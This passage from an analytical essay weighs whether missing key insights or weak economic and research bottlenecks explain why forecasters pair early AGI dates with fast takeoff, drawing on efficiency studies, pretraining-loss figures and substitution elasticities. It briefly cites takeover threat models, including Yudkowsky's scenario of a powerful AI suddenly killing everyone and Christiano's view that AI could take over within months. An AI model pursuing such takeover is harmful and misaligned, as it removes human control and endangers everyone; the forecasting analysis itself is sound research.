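- If nothing is missing, AGI comes within five years, which contributes 33 percentage points.
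- If one insight is missing, the chance is 39%, which contributes 13 points.
- If two are missing, the chance is 9%, which contributes 3 points.

She starts with a 67% chance that something is missing. If AGI arrives within five years, she should lower this to 33%, because most of the chance of AGI arriving that early comes from the case where nothing is missing. If the five years pass without AGI, she should be certain that something is missing. So for her, an early date makes a sudden jump from a missing insight *less* likely, much as Shah argued in 2021. An early takeoff could still be very fast, but only for another reason, such as AI doing the research.

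### A simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies AI that would learn the way the brain does, is one of the clearest believers in a secret sauce. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argued that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that they will never reach superintelligence however far developers scale them. His main evidence is the human cortex, which he thinks runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm. Like Yudkowsky, he points to the small size of the genome, and he adds that humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to their brain design. Many researchers have tried to work out the cortex's algorithm, but none has succeeded.

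He expects an extremely sharp takeoff. He guesses that someone could train a human-level AI of the new kind on roughly one gaming graphics chip, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. He thinks that once the approach was doing anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of work. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario from AI Futures Project in which the same progress takes millions of person-years. He thinks it would take two years at most, and that a single training run might be enough.

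His reason is that language models become useful early by imitating what people have written. The new kind of AI would have to reach human understanding by itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did in board games, and he sees nothing that would stop it at the human level. By the time it could compete with language models at all, most of the difficult work would be done.

But Byrnes doesn't expect AGI especially soon. In June 2025 he estimated "probably 5 to 25 years", or roughly 2030 to 2050, and added that nobody really knows. He doesn't rule out early dates, because deep learning went from a backwater to the centre of the field in 13 years. But he is sceptical of anything under five years, given the state of research on the brain's algorithm. In the simple model, one missing insight with an average wait of 15 years would have a 28% chance of arriving within five. His doubts about the next five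 years suggest he thinks some groundwork is needed before the last discovery could come at any moment.

A commenter on the essay argued for a slower takeoff. In the commenter's view, someone will have a weaker version of the algorithm before anyone has the complete one, and developers will combine it with language models and imitation of human work to get results earlier. The first useful system might need 1,000 times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime of learning, and closing that gap could take years. Language models also have a simple core, which the commenter thought a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took many years to develop.

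The commenter also thought that AlphaZero was a poor precedent for a sudden leap, since computers took many years to go from skilled amateur to world champion at chess and Go. The commenter estimated that even a system like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. That increase would be hard for a company already using its largest data centre, but easy if the discovery came from a few researchers with a few chips, as Byrnes expects. The objection therefore depends on how large the hardware overhang is.

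Byrnes couldn't think of anything that would hold the new AI back for years between becoming impressive and becoming superintelligent. Inefficient early algorithms plausibly could. He expects researchers to fix them quickly with the help of some 100,000 neuroscience papers that would make sense once someone understood the brain in outline. This is possible, but there are few examples in machine learning of researchers working out the details so fast.

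He also had to explain why nobody has found the core already, given how much money it would be worth. He conceded that such belated breakthroughs are rare, but gave a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He compared the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had a $1 million prize. He argued that a problem can be hard without having a complicated answer, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a lot of work to discover. He also expects that language models will only ever help researchers the way a search engine does. AI has been solving some open problems in mathematics, which counts against this. If it can do original work there, it might also find the missing algorithm, and sooner than people would by themselves.

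Byrnes expects a fast takeoff even if AI doesn't do AI research, because he believes progress will be easy enough for ordinary human effort once someone has the right algorithm. He thinks researchers who expect a fast takeoff from language models believe that further progress is hard and getting harder, but that automated research will overcome the difficulty. Both he and they expect a takeoff lasting months or a couple of years, but the belief in key insights explains only his forecast.

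### How many ideas does a strong mind need?

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued against early dates because insights are still missing. He said that a very strong mind needs "a bunch of algorithmic ideas", which evolution found through a vast search with constant feedback on which brains learned well. He thought people have few such ideas, and he wasn't impressed by the ones they have. He therefore denied that AGI is extremely likely within ten years.

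Benson-Tilsen thought that the success of language models is weak evidence that they contain the missing ideas. The models need far more data than people do, and a human with the same knowledge could do much more with it. He also argued that language models mostly copy concepts that people have already put into words, whereas a child forms her own concept of a chair and then attaches the word to it. He complained that people who confidently expect AGI soon assume AI will master creative work because it has mastered so many other tasks, without explaining why the trend should extend that far.

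Demski estimated a roughly 50% chance of AI that can improve itself rapidly and without limit by 2029. He agreed that language models were bad at new problems. When he asked them for original proofs, their arguments were often plausible but contained a hidden logical error. But he pointed out that AI companies had substantially changed their methods twice in about four years, first to train models to chat and then to train them to reason. He expected them to do so again whenever existing methods stopped working.

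If his two changes count as insights of the right size, the pace is about one every two years. At that pace, the chance of AGI within five years would be 92% if one more insight is needed and 11% if five more are. So two people who agree on the pace could still disagree about whether AGI is near, because one thinks one idea is missing and the other thinks five are. Benson-Tilsen would probably not accept this pace, since training a model to chat is hardly comparable to what evolution found.

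An observer compared the debate to whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen could keep naming things that language models can't do, and Demski could keep suggesting remedies, but there would always be more gaps that nobody had named. Demski replied that researchers can keep trying after failures, and that they don't have to close every gap themselves. They only need AI that is good enough at research to close the rest, after which progress would speed up. So AGI may require many more insights even if people have to find few or none of them. The date and the speed of takeoff would then both depend on how soon AI becomes useful for research.

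Events since the debate favour Demski on at least one point. The poor proofs he complained about were good evidence of a limit at the time, but no longer are, now that AI is solving some open problems in mathematics. This doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen's argument, because mathematicians can check a proof with certainty, and founding a new science may be a different kind of task. But Benson-Tilsen can no longer rely on AI being generally weak at new problems.

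Demski admitted that his opinion was unstable. His median date for superintelligence was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen, and less than ten years away after he talked to Kokotajlo. If an AI researcher who has thought for years about how many ideas are missing changes his estimate this much depending on whom he talks to, most people's answers to a survey question about the number of missing ideas would not be very reliable.

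### What researchers said in 2026

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that scaling might be enough to reach AGI, but that "one or two more big breakthroughs" would probably be needed. He mentioned learning continually after training, better memory, and long-term planning. He expected AGI in five to ten years. His definition of AGI is stricter than the usual one because it covers everything the human mind can do, including inventing a theory like general relativity, and he would add physical skill.

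One or two breakthroughs in five to ten years means one every two and a half to ten years. Hassabis then shortened his timeline. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, in June that it would take three to five, and in October two to three. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* also reports the October forecast. In the simple model, nine months of waiting can't account for this change. Hassabis must have come to think either that fewer breakthroughs were missing or that they would arrive faster. The Chinese report gives progress at Isomorphic Labs, his drug-discovery company, as one of his reasons, which is evidence about the pace of AI in general more than about a particular missing breakthrough.

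Hassabis, the best-known current believer in one or two missing breakthroughs, combines an early date with a takeoff that is not especially abrupt. 澎湃新闻 reported that in June he predicted an effect ten times as large as that of the industrial revolution and ten times as fast, so that a century of change would happen in a decade. If this meant a century of 3% economic growth in ten years, output would grow by about 34% a year. It would double about every two years but never within a single year, which makes this a slow takeoff by Christiano's measure.

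Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error), thinks more is missing. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that language models are roughly a quarter of intelligence. We can't turn that figure into a date without knowing how quickly the other three quarters will come. Sutton wants AI that learns continuously from its own experience. One of the main obstacles is that neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, but he considers this "totally curable". In *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, Byrnes (2026) repeated that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

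The earliest dates come from people who extrapolate from existing systems. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, with a 35–65% chance that it will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Most of their methods extend recent trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Extending these trends makes sense if existing systems lack nothing essential, or if AI will find whatever they lack. They expect automated research to lead to an intelligence explosion, and this forecast does not rely on any single discovery.

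| Forecaster | What is still missing | Date | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | A new learning algorithm | Probably 5–25 years from 2025 | Two years at most, perhaps much less |
| Hassabis | Probably one or two breakthroughs | 5–10 years in January 2026, 2–3 years by October | A century of change in a decade |
| Demski | Gaps that AI can help to close | About 50% by 2029 | Rapid self-improvement |
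| Lifland and colleagues | Nothing that would break current trends | 35–65% before 2028 | An intelligence explosion, starting in 2027 |

Four forecasts are too few to show a correlation, and these forecasters attracted attention partly because their views are unusual. But if believing that key insights are missing explained why short timelines and fast-takeoff forecasts go together, Byrnes should have the earliest date, and he has the latest. The people who expect both an early date and a fast takeoff think that little or nothing is missing.

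Christiano now also expects both an early date and a fast takeoff. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported in November that Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. According to Mowshowitz, a METR report that AI research was accelerating led many people to revise their forecasts that month. Christiano had argued for years that AGI would not depend on a secret sauce, and he didn't need to change that view to expect both.

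## Does AI progress come from a few large insights?

Researchers can measure how much past innovations contributed to AI progress, though nobody can count the insights that AGI still needs. If a handful of discoveries produced most of the progress so far, that is some reason to expect a handful more to produce the rest.

### What an innovation is worth

Researchers often measure an innovation by the computation it saves. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, algorithmic efficiency has risen tenfold, and a company that adopts it does as well as if it had ten times as many chips. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that developers in 2019 could match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system, with 44 times less computation.

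These gains multiply, so they are easiest to compare by counting doublings. An eightfold gain is three doublings, and a 64-fold gain is six, or twice as much progress.

In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, doubling every eight months. They attributed a 60-fold gain to the switch to the transformer, which is about six of the fourteen doublings. That is a lot for one innovation, but less than half of the total. A commenter on Tyre's post cited a lower estimate from Epoch AI, which attributed 23% of the algorithmic improvement since the transformer's publication to the transformer itself.

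The total is uncertain too. Estimates of it usually count as algorithmic progress whatever improvement the growth in computation doesn't explain, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares to the way economists estimate productivity. Whitfill has argued that Epoch AI's figure may be about ten times too high, because the models with the most computation also tend to look the most efficient. If so, a 60-fold gain from the transformer would be more than half of the total. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that estimates of the pace still differ by a factor of ten.

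### How many innovations account for the gain?

A residual can't show which innovations produced it, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested innovations individually in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They replaced one component of a small modern transformer at a time with an older version and measured how much more computation the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the innovations reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

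Together, the tested changes gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so some of the changes must partly do the same job. Adding other researchers' estimates for untested changes, such as better data, still brought the total to less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

They then trained models of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the amount of computation. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they got a much larger total:

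| Innovation | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Switching from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and training data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

So two innovations account for 88% of the gain. The second, from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study, corrected an influential 2020 recipe that allocated too much computation to larger models and too little to more training text. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than Epoch AI's. Even if many small innovations make up the entire difference, the two large ones would still account for a little over 70% of the doublings.

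This is the best evidence that a few innovations dominate, but it relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), tiny by the standards of 2023. The exact figures depend heavily on how quickly the transformer's advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two growth rates by 25% in either direction, and the two innovations still accounted for most of the progress. They also had to assume that developers followed the 2020 recipe, which is unclear for many models.

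The transformer may not be a single insight either, since it could be counted as the last of several smaller steps. Its central mechanism, self-attention, lets a network weigh how relevant each word in a passage is to every other word. Several papers had introduced self-attention before Google researchers showed in 2017 that a language model could work without the recurrent layers used in earlier models.

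Progress since the transformer looks less concentrated. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public model designs and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold, while better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. The data improved because people collected text from more of the Internet and got better at filtering it. This is closer to Hanson's picture, in which a mind is powerful because of its content, than to one in which progress comes from a key insight about how to think.

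But small models have little room to store their training text, so they benefit more from carefully chosen text than large ones do. Patel and Han also think model research contributed mostly by making it possible to use far more chips. Larger training runs tend to break down in new ways, and fixing those failures doesn't show up as a reduction in computation.

### A large insight can have gradual effects

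In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a transformer needed about eight times less computation than an LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017 and, even for an early version of the transformer, 352-fold at those of 2023. The transformer became more valuable without a second discovery, as developers used more chips over several years. So someone can believe that one insight supplied most of the progress and still expect a slow takeoff.

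The effect would have been much more sudden if researchers had discovered the transformer in 2023, when the chips to exploit it already existed. They could then have had the whole 352-fold gain as soon as they got the design working. Past insights produced gains gradually partly because computing power was growing alongside them. A similar insight today could be applied in enormous data centres that already exist, so the smooth record since 2017 is weaker evidence against a hardware overhang than it seems.

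Innovations of this kind are also hard to recognise. One that helps only a little in a small experiment might help a lot in a large one, and some could even make small models worse. A small team with few chips might discard such an idea without realising its value. This makes Yudkowsky's "brain in a basement" scenario less likely, but it doesn't rule out a large company finding an insight and keeping it secret.

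*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training computation to use them. Even a large algorithmic advance would then have a limited effect until more chips arrived. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this counts against a takeoff driven by software alone, but thinks the effect is small. He argues that AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and that computation doesn't grow enough in that time to inflate the measured progress much.

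The choice of starting point can matter more than the interval. Mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each word, gain about 63% a year against an LSTM as budgets grow. Their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold, so that comparison shows no progress.

### Were reasoning models one insight?

These studies leave out reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to reasoning improved models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would, though reasoning models cost much more to run. A tenfold increase is a little over three doublings, so reasoning was a large innovation but smaller than the transformer.

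Several benchmark trends sped up at around the same time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as it had in the previous two years. METR measures a "time horizon", the length of task that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The time horizon's growth rate rose by 40% in October 2024.

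The index sped up five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. The date of a trend break is hard to estimate precisely, but the gap is a reason to suspect that other changes contributed. Epoch AI points out that in the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, used more computation on each answer, and had models write out their reasoning. A fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, didn't speed up. This may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

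The trends also differ between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Nostalgebraist suspected that this was the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later, though many people attribute it to AI agents that help with programming. If so, Anthropic took about a year to get the benefit after o1 had shown that the approach worked, evidently because a company also had to learn how to use the idea on a large scale.

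Reasoning models have also kept improving for reasons unrelated to pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared models that had downloadable weights and were equally good at predicting text. Their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall. A single trick that companies could switch on would have raised scores once and then stopped helping.

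Training models to reason therefore looks like an insight that opened a new direction, followed by years of scaling and refinement. It seems to have roughly doubled the pace of progress without a sudden leap. Progress has stayed fast since then, and Tadepalli cites time horizons that double every four to seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

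### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published pretraining figures that could reflect a large discovery. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen before. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

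One large insight could produce this pattern, but so could many small ones that arrive together. Suppose a company finds forty improvements that each lower the loss by 0.005. If it puts them all into its next model, the loss falls by 0.2, the same as it would from a single discovery of that size.

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks something like this happened. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could train on chips it hadn't been using well. On this account, the acceleration came from ordinary research and underused computing power. gw doesn't claim to know that this is right, but anyone who attributes the acceleration to a great discovery would need to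 show that the discovery explains it better.

The earlier figures support this reading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Some of the sevenfold contrast therefore reflects how slow OpenAI had been before. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish technology site Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 and that the decline sped up less clearly afterwards. A key insight known across the industry should have sped up the decline similarly at both companies, though OpenAI might have kept such an insight to itself.

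The size of the break is also uncertain. Techkoll reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into units, partway through the series. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact, which Mowshowitz thought possible but unlikely.

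A lower loss also doesn't translate directly into greater ability. OpenAI's loss shows a break in early 2026, but Epoch AI's index and a similar one from METR do not. Conversely, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure, as Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

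To find out whether one insight was responsible, researchers would need to know how much computation each model used and how well it performed with each change left out. That would mean repeating the experiment by Gundlach and colleagues at a scale that would cost far more.

In Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that modern AI looks like a collection of separate techniques but has a simple core, which researchers found long ago. Most of the techniques, he says, draw on the intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a model to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, intelligence may need few insights in total, and researchers may already have all of them. That would favour short timelines without giving any reason to expect a final jump.

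### Smooth histories and short genomes

Algorithms in older fields also tended to improve smoothly. In 2013 Katja Grace, who later led research at AI Impacts, looked at decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* recounts her finding that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. The algorithmic improvements were mostly incremental and fairly smooth over time. Grace warned that the data were noisy and that she had probably picked fields with unusually fast progress.

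This fits with Hanson's evidence from innovation and citations, but it is more relevant to takeoff than to insights. As *Secret sauce for intelligence* points out, key insights may not usually cause jumps, so a lack of past jumps doesn't show that there were no key insights.

The strongest reason to think that intelligence has a compact design is the size of the human genome, which Yudkowsky cited against Hanson. The genome has about three billion letters, and each takes two bits to record because there are four possible letters, which gives Yudkowsky's figure of 750 megabytes. That is an upper bound on what evolution had to specify, but not on what a brain learns. The code for training a language model is likewise tiny compared with the trained model.

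A compact design can still contain many insights. Seven hundred and fifty megabytes can hold the text of about a thousand long novels. Even if the brain's learning methods take up only a hundredth of that space, they could consist of thousands of separate tricks of a kilobyte or two each.

A short design can also be very hard to find. A program of one kilobyte is a string of about 8,000 bits, and the number of such strings has more than 2,400 digits. Nobody could try them all, so a search succeeds only if partial successes guide it. Evolution had this guidance, because a slightly better brain helped its owner survive. Researchers have it too when half an idea already improves their results. If an idea does nothing until it is complete, they have to find it by reasoning or luck. It is then likely to arrive late, and it may have sudden effects. This is another reason someone who believes in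 a key insight might expect a fast takeoff but a long timeline.

However, a training run might find the missing design before any researcher thinks of it. *Secret sauce for intelligence* notes that evolution discovered human intelligence by blind search, and machine learning is also a kind of search.

### Why the last step could be different

These measurements can't settle whether AGI needs another large insight, or when one would come. Large insights are too rare for their past frequency to help much in predicting the next one. Suppose that discoveries as important as the transformer arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and that there was exactly one between 2012 and 2023. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about one every four centuries to one every two years.

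The efficiency studies compare how much computation two methods need to reach the same performance, so they can't measure an advance that reaches a level the old method never would, however many chips a company used. Byrnes thinks the brain's learning algorithm is such an advance, because he expects that no amount of scaling will take language models to superintelligence. A history of steady savings in computation can't show that he is wrong, nor can the transformer's 72% show that he is right, because that figure measures how much less computation transformers need to do what an LSTM could, in principle, also have done.

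## Could weak economic bottlenecks be the shared premise?

Someone who doesn't think AGI depends on a key insight can still expect early AGI and a fast takeoff if she thinks bottlenecks are weak. A bottleneck is an input or step that limits the whole process, however much everything else improves. Some bottlenecks, such as regulation, hesitant customers and the need for physical work, slow the deployment of AI in the economy. Others, mainly scarce chips and long experiments, slow research. The two kinds affect the forecasts differently.

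### Slow deployment makes takeoff look faster

In the 2021 chat about Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky said he expected world growth to stay at about 5% a year until a powerful AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought weaker AI could do many clever things, but that the law would keep people from using them. He said scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but then need years to get permission to sell it. He thought that regulation accounts for most of the cost of aircraft and medical technology, and that flawless machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place. In his view, an invention can succeed economically only if it is clever enough to get around the bureaucracy. He thought a company with a world-ending AI might also be able to use it to build a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved the car.

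Christiano expected weaker AI to improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might refuse to build such things, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He also expected deployment to speed up gradually as AI improved. By the end of the conversation, he concluded that regulation was why Yudkowsky could expect a model that ends the world to appear suddenly, but not one that earns a fortune.

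Suppose that AI capable of raising growth to 20% a year appears in 2028, and superintelligence follows in 2033. If businesses adopt the weaker AI at once, the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's measure. If businesses take a decade to start adopting it, growth might stay at 3% until 2033. The economy would then be only 16% larger when superintelligence arrives and doubles it within a year, which counts as a fast takeoff even though the same technology arrives on the same dates.

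So if takeoff is measured by economic output, weak deployment bottlenecks bring economic effects earlier but make takeoff slower. Yudkowsky and Christiano fit this pattern, since Yudkowsky expected both stronger obstacles and a faster takeoff than Christiano did. Bostrom's measure of takeoff speed doesn't involve output, so deployment has no direct effect on it. Believing that deployment will be easy therefore can't explain why people who expect AGI soon also expect what Christiano would call a fast takeoff.

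Deployment can affect research indirectly by funding it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, the revenue buys chips and data, and these produce better AI. Slow adoption would weaken that loop, delaying AGI and slowing progress afterward. The economists think such loops already operate within individual companies, but they expect economy-wide loops to be slower than the one in which AI improves its own algorithms. Investors can also fund research in advance, so it doesn't have to wait for sales.

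A bottleneck can also disappear suddenly. Christiano told Yudkowsky that a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. By then, the AI would be much better than when it could first have helped. This would resemble a hardware overhang, but with unused ability instead of unused chips.

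The evidence on deployment so far is mixed. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, yet researchers who tracked the Danish labour market found minimal effects through early 2024. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, and electricity took decades to raise measured productivity. Yudkowsky predicted small early effects, but they don't refute Christiano, whose view requires large effects only in the last few years before very powerful AI.

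### A hundred times the researchers, the same chips

Research bottlenecks are a better candidate, because they can both delay AGI and slow progress after it. Suppose AI gives a company a hundred times as much research labour but no extra chips. Better thinking can replace some experiments, since good researchers choose more promising ideas and learn more from small tests, but the remaining experiments still need chips. How much research speeds up therefore depends on how well labour can substitute for computing power.

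Economists often describe this with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) applied to AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *F* is effective research effort, *K* is computing power for research, *L* is labour by people and AIs, and γ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K* to the power γ times *L* to the power 1 − γ.

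Suppose *K* is 1, both inputs have a weight of one half, and *L* rises from 1 to 100. If σ is 2, the exponent inside the brackets is one half, so research effort is (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30 times its starting level. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so research effort is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or just under 2 times its starting level. The table gives research effort as a multiple of its starting level.

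| Elasticity | Labour doubles | Labour rises a hundredfold | Labour is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | No ceiling |

If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits how fast research can go, however much labour is added. Whitfill and Wu conclude that an intelligence explosion is implausible in this case, because it would require new ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Above 1, an explosion is possible but depends on the returns to research effort. The limit doesn't necessarily make takeoff slow, though. With an elasticity of 0.8, research could still speed up several times over before the shortage of chips held it back.

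The elasticity has little effect when labour only doubles but a very large one when labour rises a hundredfold, so it should affect takeoff forecasts much more than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In a simple example, AGI is six years of research away at today's pace, superintelligence is another ten, and progress is proportional to research effort. AI doubles research labour now and multiplies it by a hundred once AGI arrives, while the stock of chips stays fixed.

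| Elasticity | Time until AGI | Time from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 years | 5 years |
| 2 | 4.1 years | 4 months |

Two forecasters who disagree about this elasticity differ by about five months on the AGI date and by more than four and a half years on the length of the takeoff. In reality, companies also keep buying chips before AGI, which limits how far labour can outgrow computing power, so the elasticity matters even less for the date. It would matter more if AI multiplied research labour tenfold several years before AGI. Weak research bottlenecks can both shorten timelines and speed up takeoff, but on these numbers they are mostly a reason to expect a fast takeoff.

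### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by buying a lot more computing power per employee, the two inputs must be easy to substitute.

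This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, high enough for a hundredfold increase in labour to raise research effort about 35-fold in the simple case above. But the models that companies want to improve have also grown, so a useful experiment may need more computing power than it used to. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second analysis, in which the input was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its leading models, and got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is meaningless in the formula, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

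The two analyses draw opposite conclusions from the same spending. Computing power got cheaper and companies bought much more of it, which looks like substitution of computing power for labor. But models grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for experiments anyway, as if they had no substitute for them.

Neither number is reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90%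 of OpenAI's research and development computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio doesn't affect the elasticities if it is the same factor every year, but both could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

The high estimate is also fragile. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold that is crucial in their theory. The low estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

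Even if the historical estimate is correct, it might not apply to AIs doing research, which could be better than people at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones. They could then run many more useful experiments on the same chips. Such predictions can be hard, though. The transformer's advantage, for example, was much smaller in small experiments than at full scale.

Newer work hasn't settled the matter. In September 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, called their earlier findings inconclusive. The paper proposes measuring directly how much improvements in AI speed up research, without first working out the whole formula. By its rough calculation, progress would keep accelerating without extra chips or people if each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. It estimates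 that the actual increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising.

They also point out that bottlenecks can interrupt an acceleration after it starts. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needs any computing power, overall efficiency only doubles. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Progress might then speed up briefly and stall until AI learns to do the rest of the work.

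### Weak links

Growth economists similarly argue that an economy's weakest tasks limit its total output, so improving the other tasks soon stops helping. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1, which means that more of one task can't easily make up for too little of another. Automation accounts for around half of past economic growth in this model, according to a summary from Princeton (2026). Jones and Tonetti find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so moving a task from people to machines raises growth. But the tasks still left to people then hold back total output.

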